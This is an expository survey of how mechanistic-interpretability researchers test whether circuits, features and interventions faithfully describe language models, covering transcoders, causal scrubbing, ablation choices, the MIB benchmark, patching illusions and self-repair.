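### Circuits that skip steps

A transcoder can reproduce an MLP's output and still misrepresent how the MLP computes it. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained transcoders to imitate a model that takes the absolute value of each number in a list. They normally learned the correct method, with one feature for positive values and one for negative values of each number. But when a particular list made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a single feature for that whole list, because this reduced the sparsity penalty. The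 original model had no such feature. Training the transcoder to also match how the original's output responds to small changes in input largely solved the problem in this toy model.

Cross-layer transcoders can also leave out whole steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at a conference in 2026, demonstrates this with a two-layer model that the researchers built by hand. Its four inputs are each 1 or −1, and it checks whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. The first layer computes

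$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

and the second computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$. If both pairs differ, two of the four values are 1 and the answer is 1. Otherwise, the answer is 0.

The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. A graph based on them would show the inputs determining the answer in one step, although the model needs two. Separate transcoders for each layer recovered both steps.

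The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, the penalty depends on the combined length of all the vectors that a feature writes. Suppose a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers. The combined length is $\sqrt{1+1+1+1} = 2$, whereas four separate features that each wrote one of these vectors would have a total length of 4. Having an active feature write to later layers therefore adds less to the penalty than activating a separate feature for each layer.

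There are signs of the same problem in real models. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had over three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. The two kinds also led to different explanations of how Gemma 2 2B recites a software licence. Separate transcoders revealed general features for lists of present-tense verbs, and steering these features also changed the verb's form in an invented licence. The cross-layer graph had no equivalent features and suggested that the model had only memorised the text.

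This evidence is preliminary because nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma, and the two sets of transcoders came from different developers, so the architecture may not be the only reason their results differed. The joint report on Neuronpedia also describes transcoders that used more features in later layers, until a sharp drop near the end. One proposed remedy is to penalise what a feature writes to each layer separately, but when a researcher briefly tried this on Qwen3, the spread of active features across layers changed little.

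One critic argued that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it makes wrong predictions about new inputs, and asked for a test on inputs other than 1 and −1. Lange, who trained the cross-layer transcoders on the toy model, agreed that such a test would be useful but replied that two methods of multiplication can give the same answer on every input and still be different. The shallow circuit also implies that, on the original 16 inputs, the model would still answer correctly if the second layer could no longer read the first layer's results, but cutting that connection breaks the model.

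## Which tests show that a feature or circuit drives the output?

A circuit can match a model's outputs without describing how the model produces them, so researchers usually need several tests. Each test rules out only some of the ways a circuit could be wrong.

| Test | What a good result rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the component | The behaviour doesn't depend on it | The ablation may have damaged the model in general |
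| Keep only the circuit | The circuit lacks an essential part | It may have useless parts, or the model may have a second mechanism |
| Swap in values from another input | The component carries nothing that differs between the inputs | It may only pass the information along |
| Predict a specific new answer | The change merely disrupted the model | A rival account may predict the same answer |
| Repeat on unseen inputs | The circuit fits only the examples used to find it | It may fail on other kinds of input |
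| Compare with random circuits of equal size | Any circuit that large would do as well | A better circuit may exist |

A specific prediction is unlikely to come true by chance. Disrupting Claude 3.5 Haiku's Texas features could have produced almost any wrong answer, but replacing them with California features produced "Sacramento", California's capital.

### Swapping an intermediate result

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) tests whether a network follows a particular algorithm. This is a fuller hypothesis than a list of attention heads, because it includes what the parts of the network compute.

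Their example is a network that adds three numbers. Suppose it adds the first two, stores the sum at some location $L$, and then adds the third. To test this, a researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) and on (4, 5, 6), then repeats the first run but replaces the activation at $L$ with the one from the second run. If the hypothesis is right, the network adds 4 + 5 to 3 and outputs 12. If $L$ held only the first number, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If $L$ held the sum of all three, the output would be 15, and if $L$ had no effect on the output, it would still be 6.

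Geiger and colleagues call this swap an interchange intervention. It is activation patching with a prediction attached. If $C$ is the algorithm, $N$ the network and $S$ the variable that $L$ should represent, the hypothesis requires

$$C^{\,S \leftarrow a'}(a) = N^{\,L \leftarrow a'}(a)$$

for every pair of inputs $a$ and $a'$, where the arrow means taking the value from the run on $a'$. If this holds for each variable in the algorithm, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. It can be much simpler than the network and still predict the effect of every such swap.

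They applied the method to BERT after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences combined words such as "every", "no" and "not every", and an algorithm that compares matching phrases supplied the correct labels. BERT was right on 88.5% of test examples, compared with 46.3% for an LSTM, an older type of network.

To test whether BERT had learned something like the labelling algorithm, Geiger and colleagues swapped activations between all pairs of 1,000 examples, then looked for the largest group of examples within which every swap gave the predicted answer. For almost every step of the algorithm, BERT had a location with a sizeable group, while the LSTM's groups were much smaller. These sizes are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same examples to choose the best location and to measure its success.

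The experiment also distinguished the information BERT represents from the information it uses. Probes could read the relation between the two sentences' object phrases at nearly every location tested, but swaps had the predicted effect at only a few of them.

### Making every swap that shouldn't matter

Lawrence Chan and colleagues took a complementary approach in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). They make all the swaps that the hypothesis implies should leave the answer unchanged, rather than predicting how a swap will change it.

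Take a model that reads three numbers and reports whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, and D combines the results, while component C and the third number don't matter. On the input (5, 6, 7), causal scrubbing then makes these replacements:

1. A gets its activation from another input whose first number is greater than 3, such as (8, 0, 4).
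2. B gets its activation from a separately chosen input whose second number is greater than 3.
3. C gets its activation from any input at all.

The full algorithm works backwards from the output and applies the same rule at every step. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform as well as before.

Suppose a researcher overlooked B and claimed that only A matters. On (2, 8, 5), the correct answer is yes because of the second number, but B would get its activation from a random input. If that input's numbers are random digits from 0 to 9, its second number is 3 or less 40% of the time, and the model would then wrongly answer no.

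Causal scrubbing also tests what each part of a circuit does. Ablating everything outside the circuit leaves A in place, so the score is the same whether the researcher believes A checks for numbers above 3 or for even numbers. Causal scrubbing can distinguish these claims because they allow different swaps.

Redwood Research tested causal scrubbing on a small transformer that judges whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. The team hypothesized that two attention heads check whether the numbers of opening and closing parentheses match and whether the sequence starts with an opening one, while a third checks the nesting. Under the test, the model kept 88% or 84% of its performance when the hypothesis included details about how one of the two checks works, depending on the check, and 72% when it included details about both. A more specific hypothesis allows more activations to be swapped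 between inputs, so it has more chances to fail.

They also tested the standard account of induction heads, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found badly incomplete. In their test, it recovered only 35% of performance. Changing the account so that the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, along with a few other changes, increased the recovered performance to 86%.

One limit of causal scrubbing is that it can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. Few researchers adopted the method. Buck Shlegeris, one of its developers, later suggested in a comment that this was because it is fairly annoying to implement and makes explanations look bad, which he thought they were. He doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of anything but a toy model. Another commenter replied that the method had worked quite well on tiny models, including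 some that do modular arithmetic.

### How much of the score comes from the test?

Most researchers still report a circuit's faithfulness, the share of performance that remains when they ablate everything else. Miller and colleagues, who found that the IOI circuit's score of 87% depends on the procedure, list six choices behind such a score:

- the size of the units, such as heads, neurons or features
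- whether to ablate units, connections or whole paths
- what to put in place of the missing activations
- which token positions to ablate
- whether to corrupt a clean run or restore a corrupted one
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

The IOI circuit's score also depended on smaller details. It rose when the researchers averaged the replacement activations over more sentences, and it was higher when the repeated name came first rather than second in the opening clause. On a few prompts, the circuit scored tens of thousands of percent.

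Ablating everything outside the circuit in a clean run is a better test of whether the circuit is enough by itself than restoring only the circuit's activations in a corrupted run. With restoration, the clean information can leave the circuit and reach the output along other connections, which the ablation prevents.

A good circuit-finding method can appear to fail if it uses a different type of ablation from the one used to define the correct circuit. ACDC and two other automatic methods had seemed unable to recover the correct circuits in two tiny transformers compiled from known programs. But those circuits were defined using zero ablation, while the methods used resampling or an approximation to it. When Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuits using resampling, and had all three methods score connections, every method recovered both circuits perfectly.

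A faithfulness score is therefore useful for comparing circuits under the same procedure, but scores from different papers may not be comparable.

### Better than chance, worse than the ideal

A score also needs something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. Two came from compiled transformers. The others were the IOI circuit and the circuit for choosing a later year, both in GPT-2 small, and circuits for induction and Python documentation in small transformers. Three of the tests are strict:

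- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should each have a roughly even chance of scoring higher, which the researchers set at between 40% and 60%. A circuit that kept 87% of the logit difference on every prompt would never beat the model, so it would fail.
- Independence: after the researchers ablate the circuit, the remaining model's scores should be unrelated to the intact model's scores.
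- Minimality: every connection should matter more than an irrelevant one. To find out how much an irrelevant connection matters, the researchers add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new connections and measure the change.

Both compiled circuits passed all three tests. The induction circuit passed the independence and minimality tests, the documentation circuit passed only the minimality test, and the two GPT-2 circuits failed all three. The researchers could remove about 20% of the connections in the IOI circuit and about half of those in the circuit for years with little effect on faithfulness.

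A poor circuit could pass the strict equivalence or independence test if there were too few prompts, because a circuit passes when the data show no clear difference from the ideal. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

They also compared each circuit with 100 random ones. The two GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. This shows that the published circuits are far from arbitrary, though the result is less surprising than it sounds, because a random 90% of the connections will usually omit some that the task needs.

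Ablating any of the four circuits found in trained models did more damage than ablating a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. But when the researchers replaced activations with those from matched prompts, replacing them only in either GPT-2 circuit did more damage than replacing them throughout the model. This didn't happen when they set activations to zero instead. The amount of damage is therefore not a reliable measure of how much of the mechanism a circuit contains.

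### Two scores for a method

Researchers who develop circuit-finding methods need to compare the methods as well as individual circuits. In the circuit track of MIB, Mueller and colleagues do this with two scores, because people use faithfulness both to find the parts of a model that help it perform a task well and to find a small circuit that behaves like the model, including when the model is wrong.

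Each method ranks a model's connections by importance. The benchmark then builds nine circuits, containing up to 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the model. The whole model, whose faithfulness is 1 by definition, provides a tenth point. If $f(k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit containing a share $k$ of the model, the scores are

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

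The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and zero is best. The benchmark approximates both by adding the areas of strips between neighbouring circuit sizes. Suppose faithfulness is 0.6 for a circuit containing 20% of the model and 0.8 for one containing 50%. The strip between them is 0.3 wide and the average faithfulness is 0.7, so it adds 0.21 to the CPR and 0.09 to the CMD.

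CPR and CMD give conflicting results when a circuit outperforms the model. If circuits of every size had a faithfulness of 1.4, the CPR would be an excellent 1.4, but the CMD would be 0.4, the same as if they all had a faithfulness of 0.6.

Shrinking an already small circuit barely changes either score. Half of the area lies between 50% and 100% of the model, and only a hundredth lies below 1%. A method that found a perfect circuit with 0.1% of the connections would therefore score only slightly better than one that needed 1%.

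In the original comparison, integrated gradients did better than ordinary attribution patching, and scoring connections did better than scoring whole components. Replacing activations with ones from matched prompts worked better than other common replacements. A method that learns which connections to mask also did well.

### The 2025 competition and after

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used MIB with hidden test examples. Three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods. Philipp Mondorf and colleagues combined the scores of several existing methods. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues resampled the data and discarded connections whose effect changed sign between samples, then controlled the mix of helpful and opposing connections. Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from input to output.

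The table shows results on the IOI task for these entries and two existing methods.

| Method | GPT-2 small: CPR | GPT-2 small: CMD | Qwen 2.5 0.5B: CPR | Qwen 2.5 0.5B: CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 0.03 | 1.63 | 0.02 |
| Combined scores | 2.43 | 0.03 | 1.88 | 0.02 |
| Stable connections | 1.89 | 0.02 | 1.71 | 0.01 |
| Whole paths | 2.24 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.57 |

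Random rankings had a CMD of 0.75 in GPT-2 and 0.72 in Qwen. Combining scores gave the strongest CPR results, and selecting stable connections gave especially good CMD results. However, EAP-IG's CMD on this task was already so low that it could improve only slightly. The stable-connection method also did much worse than EAP-IG on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B, with a CMD of 0.45 versus 0.14. Scoring whole paths worked well in GPT-2 but badly in Qwen.

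The table's two scores must come from different circuits. A CPR of 2.43 means the curve averages 1.43 above the ideal value of 1, so the same circuits would have a CMD of at least 1.43. The circuits for CPR probably contain the connections that contribute most to the right answer, while those for CMD also include strong connections that make that answer less likely.

Arad and colleagues kept the leaderboard open after the competition, and researchers still compare new methods on MIB. *Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026) compares its own method, JuntaLearner, with another recent method, Matryoshka Attribution. On the public test set, Matryoshka Attribution has the higher CPR, but most of its lead comes from faithfulness above 1. JuntaLearner has the better CMD, even without tuning. The CMD result is more relevant to anyone who wants to explain the model rather than improve its score.

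A high score still doesn't show that a method found the only possible circuit. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) applied two methods to models that grade text and kept the top 200 connections from each. On average, the two sets shared about 118 connections, or 42% of all the connections that either method chose. Chance would rarely produce an overlap above 5.8%, so the methods clearly detect something in common, but they produce rather different circuits. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software library, includes several types of method so that users can check one against another, and recommends EAP-IG as the default.

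### Models with known circuits

The most direct check would be to compare a circuit with the correct one, but *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that there is no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real transformer. Researchers therefore build models around circuits they already know:

1. They write a short program in RASP, a language whose operations resemble those of a transformer.
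2. A compiler called Tracr converts the program into a transformer's weights.
3. They train a new transformer to preserve the same computation and circuit, but with weights more like those of an ordinary model. This training uses interchange interventions.

InterpBench is a collection of models made in this way. The last step doesn't always work. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* applied it to 30 further combinations of model and task, and only 8 passed the paper's checks.

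MIB includes one InterpBench model, whose circuit is known, and measures how often a method scores a connection inside that circuit above one outside it. Random guessing would score 50%. In the competition report, EAP-IG scored 81% when it interpolated activations and 71% when it interpolated inputs, while ordinary EAP scored 78% with average activations as replacements. Yet on IOI in GPT-2 small, that version of EAP produced less faithful circuits, with a CMD of 0.29 compared with 0.03 for EAP-IG. A method that better identifies a known circuit therefore doesn't always produce more faithful circuits, though a single small model is weak evidence about which measure to trust.

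Testing a method on models with known circuits also shows what kind of mistakes it makes. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* tested three methods on 16 such models from InterpBench. Missed connections made up 72% of the errors for EAP, 75% for EAP-IG and 81% for the paper's own regression method. EAP-IG missed an average of 1.65 true connections per model and added 0.54 false ones. If the same is true of ordinary models, the connections shown in a published circuit are more trustworthy than the absence of others.

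### Guarantees beyond the test set

All these tests use a finite set of prompts, whereas *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) proves that a circuit matches its model throughout a continuous range of inputs. The method joins the circuit and the model into a single network with a shared input, then uses verification software to check that their outputs can never differ by more than a chosen amount. A second version lets the ablated components take any values they could have for inputs within a given range. In experiments on image models, circuits found by ordinary sampling stopped matching the model after tiny changes to the input. The researchers did not test language models, where verification would be much harder.

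They also show why a circuit can seem minimal when it isn't. Their toy network has two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six components. It combines the components' outputs with XOR (written $\oplus$), which gives 1 if an odd number of values are 1. The first component outputs $x_2$. The second and third both output $x_1$, the fourth and fifth both output $x_1 \oplus x_2$, and the sixth always outputs 0. The last five outputs cancel out, so the network's answer is always $x_2$.

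The first three components alone give the right answer, and removing any one of them breaks the circuit. But removing the second and third together keeps the answer right, because they cancel. An algorithm that removes one component at a time could therefore stop with a circuit three times larger than necessary. The second and fourth components also give the right answer as a pair, since $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$. This pair shares no component with the smallest circuit, which is the first component alone, yet both circuits match the network on every input.

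Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a different guarantee, that a circuit won't change if someone slightly alters the examples used to find it. Their procedure randomly deletes examples, runs any circuit-finding method on the rest, and repeats this many times. It includes a component if more than a share $\tau$ of the runs select it, excludes it if more than $\tau$ leave it out, and otherwise makes no decision. With high statistical confidence, the decisions it does make will survive up to

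$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

additions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where $p$ is the probability of deleting each example. With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p = 0.9$, the formula gives 5.67, which rounds down to 5 changes.

The researchers tried this with EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, using IOI, a harder version of IOI, and the task with years. The certified circuits had up to 80% fewer connections than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate. Certification addresses the instability that Méloux and colleagues found in EAP-IG, but only for small changes to the data. If a method made the same mistake in every run, its circuits would still be certified.

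## When does a successful intervention mislead?

A researcher can change an activation, get the output they predicted and still be wrong about how the model works. The change may have activated a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, or the model may have other mechanisms that the experiment missed. Weak effects can mislead too, because later layers sometimes make up for a part the researcher removes.

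### Waking an unused pathway

Methods such as DAS patch a single direction within an activation instead of the whole activation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that such a patch can produce the predicted output through a pathway that is normally inactive. Their smallest example takes a number $x$ and computes three hidden values:

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = 0, \qquad h_3 = x, \qquad \text{output} = 2h_2 + h_3$$

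The output is always $x$, and it comes from $h_3$. Nothing uses $h_1$. $h_2$ could affect the output, but it is zero for every input.

Now patch from another input, $x'$, along the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The hidden values become

$$h + \big(v\cdot(h'-h)\big)\,v = \left(\frac{x+x'}{2},\ \frac{x'-x}{2},\ x\right)$$

and the output is $2\cdot\frac{x'-x}{2} + x = x'$. With $x = 1$ and $x' = 5$, for example, the hidden values are $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output is 5. A researcher might conclude that this direction carries the input to the output. But patching $h_1$ alone does nothing, because nothing reads it, and patching $h_2$ alone does nothing, because it is zero on both inputs. The combined direction works because $h_1$ differs between the inputs and $h_2$ is connected to the output.

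An MLP's hidden layer allows many such combinations. In GPT-2 small, each MLP's last matrix turns 3,072 hidden values into 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the hidden layer's dimensions have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues used DAS on the IOI task to look for a direction that represents which of the two names came first. They searched the residual stream between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, and the hidden layer of an MLP between them that Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little.

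The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference. A reduction above 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average. The "disconnected part" is the part of the direction that has no effect on the output of the MLP's last matrix or, for the residual stream, on the name movers' queries.

| What the researchers patched | MLP hidden layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
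| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself. Patching the whole hidden layer slightly favoured the right name. The residual stream direction did not have this problem. After replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, the researchers also found a direction with an even stronger effect. This is the best evidence that the patch did not depend on anything the MLP had learned.

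They found the same pattern with facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching one direction in an MLP could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but not after they removed the direction's disconnected part. They also showed that ROME edits in layers 20 to 35 closely resemble interventions on a single direction, and that these interventions also failed without the disconnected part. An edit may therefore work through an idle pathway, which could explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where tracing found little effect.

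### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom helped develop DAS, object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that removing the disconnected part can also make a correct direction look wrong. In the toy network, the correct direction is $h_3$, or $(0, 0, 1)$. Part of it counts as disconnected, because a change in $h_2$ can cancel a change in $h_3$. Removing that part leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with this vector from $x' = 5$ into $x = 1$ gives 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains.

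This calculation depends on leaving the shortened vector as it is, whereas Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but in this network rescaling removes it. The rescaled vector is $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$, exactly the direction that the output reads, and patching along it gives 5. But the misleading direction leads to the same rescaled vector, so it also passes the test. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the correct one. The test therefore can't pick out the correct direction in the toy network, with or without rescaling. It is more informative in GPT-2, where later components read many directions instead of one.

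Wu and colleagues also point out that patching the MLP direction changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream direction. They regard the lower figure as a failure to find any relevant structure. The logit difference can fall by half without changing any answers, for instance when a probability drops from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues argue that the effect still matters because a circuit often has several components that send the same signal, and three components with an effect of this size would together reverse the answer.

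The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. The researchers trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so training may simply have found a direction that makes the model return the other prompt's answer.

Both groups concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about the names' positions. When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI search, the direction they found worked in 70% of cases in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The groups disagree mainly about whether to call the MLP result an illusion or a fact about the geometry of activations.

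Both positions support the same precautions. Researchers can search the residual stream, which every update at a token position must pass through, and compare the result with patching the whole component. They can repeat the search with random weights. They should also train the direction on many examples, test it on new ones and report how often the answer changes.

### When later layers compensate

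Ablation can make an important component look unimportant. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model while it completed factual prompts. When they removed one layer's contribution, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, lowered it less when a layer that promoted that answer was missing. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

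Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout had produced the backup name movers in GPT-2 small, but dropout can't be the whole explanation for such behaviour, because McGrath and colleagues found it in a model trained without dropout.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in individual attention heads on ordinary text. They compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct contribution to it:

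$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in the later layers of several model families, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes self-repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head made the right answer more likely.

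Some of this involves no other component taking over. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the model divides everything else by a smaller number, $S'$:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is 0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling compensates for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

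Another part comes from neurons that partly cancel what the head wrote. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

Such cancellation is common even without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that neighbouring layers partly reverse each other's contributions in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2. The average cosine similarity between these contributions was about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. Ablating a layer in these models would therefore probably weaken the next layer's correction too, so the measured effect would understate how much the ablated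 layer had contributed. The pattern was absent from GPT-2, on which researchers developed many of these methods.

Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is less damaging for circuit discovery than it sounds. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out when ablation understates their effects. Researchers may wrongly include or leave out components near the threshold for inclusion.

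Researchers can detect the problem by comparing a component's direct contribution with the effect of ablating it. Replacing its activation with one from another prompt usually changes the length of the residual stream less than setting it to zero does. Holding the normalisation divisor fixed prevents the rescaling, and path patching limits how many later components can respond. These steps don't settle whether the direct contribution or the ablation effect is the component's true importance.

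### Several explanations with the same score

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the usual criteria pick out a single explanation. The researchers trained small networks on Boolean functions such as XOR, which were simple enough to check every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed the causal tests for the same network, and one algorithm could match different subspaces of its activations.

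The researchers checked every candidate, so a poor search can't explain these results. The results don't show how common the problem is in language models, but there is some evidence that it occurs there too. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) cites work by Xi Chen and colleagues in which several circuits with little overlap supported the same task.

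A circuit that passes a faithfulness test is only one possible explanation. Similarly, a cross-layer transcoder can reproduce two layers' outputs while skipping a step. Méloux and colleagues point to frameworks that require an explanation to meet several complementary criteria. The most useful new test is one for which the remaining explanations predict different results, such as different answers after an intervention. If no intervention distinguishes between them, researchers should report all of them.

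### A different sample, a different circuit

Circuit discovery also has ordinary statistical error. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), another study by Méloux's group, measures how much circuits vary using the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Pairs of circuits had an average index of 0.89 on IOI in GPT-2 small and 0.64 on the task with years in Llama 3.2 1B. If each circuit had 100 connections, a pair would share about 94 of them in the first case and 78 in the second.

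The Llama circuits' error on the task with years hardly varied (standard deviation about 0.009, mean 0.22), but a stable score doesn't mean that the circuit itself is stable.

Rai and colleagues found an even lower overlap when they changed only the sample. They ran EAP-IG on two separate halves of the same dataset, keeping the top 5% of connections each time, and the two circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.58. Two random sets of that size would score about 0.03, so EAP-IG clearly detects something, but more than a quarter of the connections in each circuit were missing from the other.

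Some of this variation comes from the estimates rather than the model. On IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP's scores for individual connections varied more from prompt to prompt, relative to their average, than the exact effects of ablating those connections did. Zhang and Wang's warning score can help identify which estimates to check. Researchers can also repeat the search on several samples and report how often each connection appears, or keep only the connections that remain after resampling, as in certified circuits.

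### A different wording, a different circuit

Rewording a prompt can change which layer causal tracing assigns a fact to. To test whether whole circuits have the same problem, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, addition, continuing a repeated sequence, and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and must recall what one of the boxes contains. The variants changed the wording, the number of items or the type of name, but not the rule for finding the answer.

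The researchers used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each variant from 600 prompts, then tested each circuit on 200 prompts from another variant. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit was less faithful than the other variant's own circuit by more than random variation in the test prompts would explain. The table combines results from GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

| Task | Works in both directions | Works in one direction | Works in neither |
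|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs worked in both directions. In Qwen, a circuit found from questions about the first item in a list of eight had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth item. In all three models, IOI circuits failed in both directions when "Mary" and "John" were replaced with "Person X" and "Person Y". In GPT-2, the circuit found with ordinary names scored 0.56 on the lettered prompts, while the circuit found with the lettered prompts scored 0.83 on them.

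These counts probably overstate how often the model uses a different mechanism. The threshold allows for random variation in the test prompts but not in the prompts used to find the circuits, which is considerable. Pairs that worked in only one direction had a median Jaccard index of 0.55, barely below the 0.58 for two halves of the same dataset. The evidence is stronger for the seven pairs that failed in both directions, whose indices ranged from 0.30 to 0.48, though some of those failures were small. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals are weak evidence about tasks in general.

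Using a more varied dataset doesn't solve the problem, because one circuit can combine several mechanisms. In Llama, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition. But a circuit found from an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Of its connections, 28% appeared in both of the separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the entity-binding circuit. A researcher couldn't tell from its high scores that it contained two mechanisms.

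Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before looking for circuits. They score every connection separately for each prompt, cluster prompts with similar scores and find a circuit for each cluster. For the seven pairs that failed in both directions, the clusters largely separated the two variants without using their labels. In four of these pairs, the circuits were clearly faithful to different variants, whereas random grouping achieved this in only two. For the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. Clustering can therefore help researchers identify where mechanisms might differ, which they can test by trying each circuit on the other cluster's prompts.

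### Maps that do the computation themselves

To test whether a network follows an algorithm, researchers need a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. DAS uses a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require one. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can match any neural network to any algorithm, so passing the test with such a map would reveal nothing about the network.

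An intervention can succeed because a flexible map performs a computation that the network has not yet done. Suppose a network outputs the XOR of two bits, and an early activation stores the bits as $(0, 1)$. Someone claims that this activation represents their XOR, which is 1. A flexible map can calculate the XOR from the stored bits, and it can change the XOR to 0 by writing $(0, 0)$ into the activation. The network then outputs 0, as the claim predicts, even though only the map had computed the XOR at that point.

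Most studies restrict the map to linear functions, which blocks many such tricks, so Sutter and colleagues' proof doesn't refute those studies' results. But it shows that the results depend on an assumption about how models represent information, usually that concepts are directions. If that assumption is wrong, a linear map may miss a variable that the model uses. Once researchers allow more flexible maps, they have no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept for a better fit.

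Controls can help, as they do with flexible probes. Researchers can choose the type of map before seeing the results and test it on examples they didn't use to fit it. They can also try to fit the same type of map to a network with random weights, or to an algorithm they know the network doesn't follow. If the map fits equally well in either case, its success with the original network is no evidence for the proposed algorithm.
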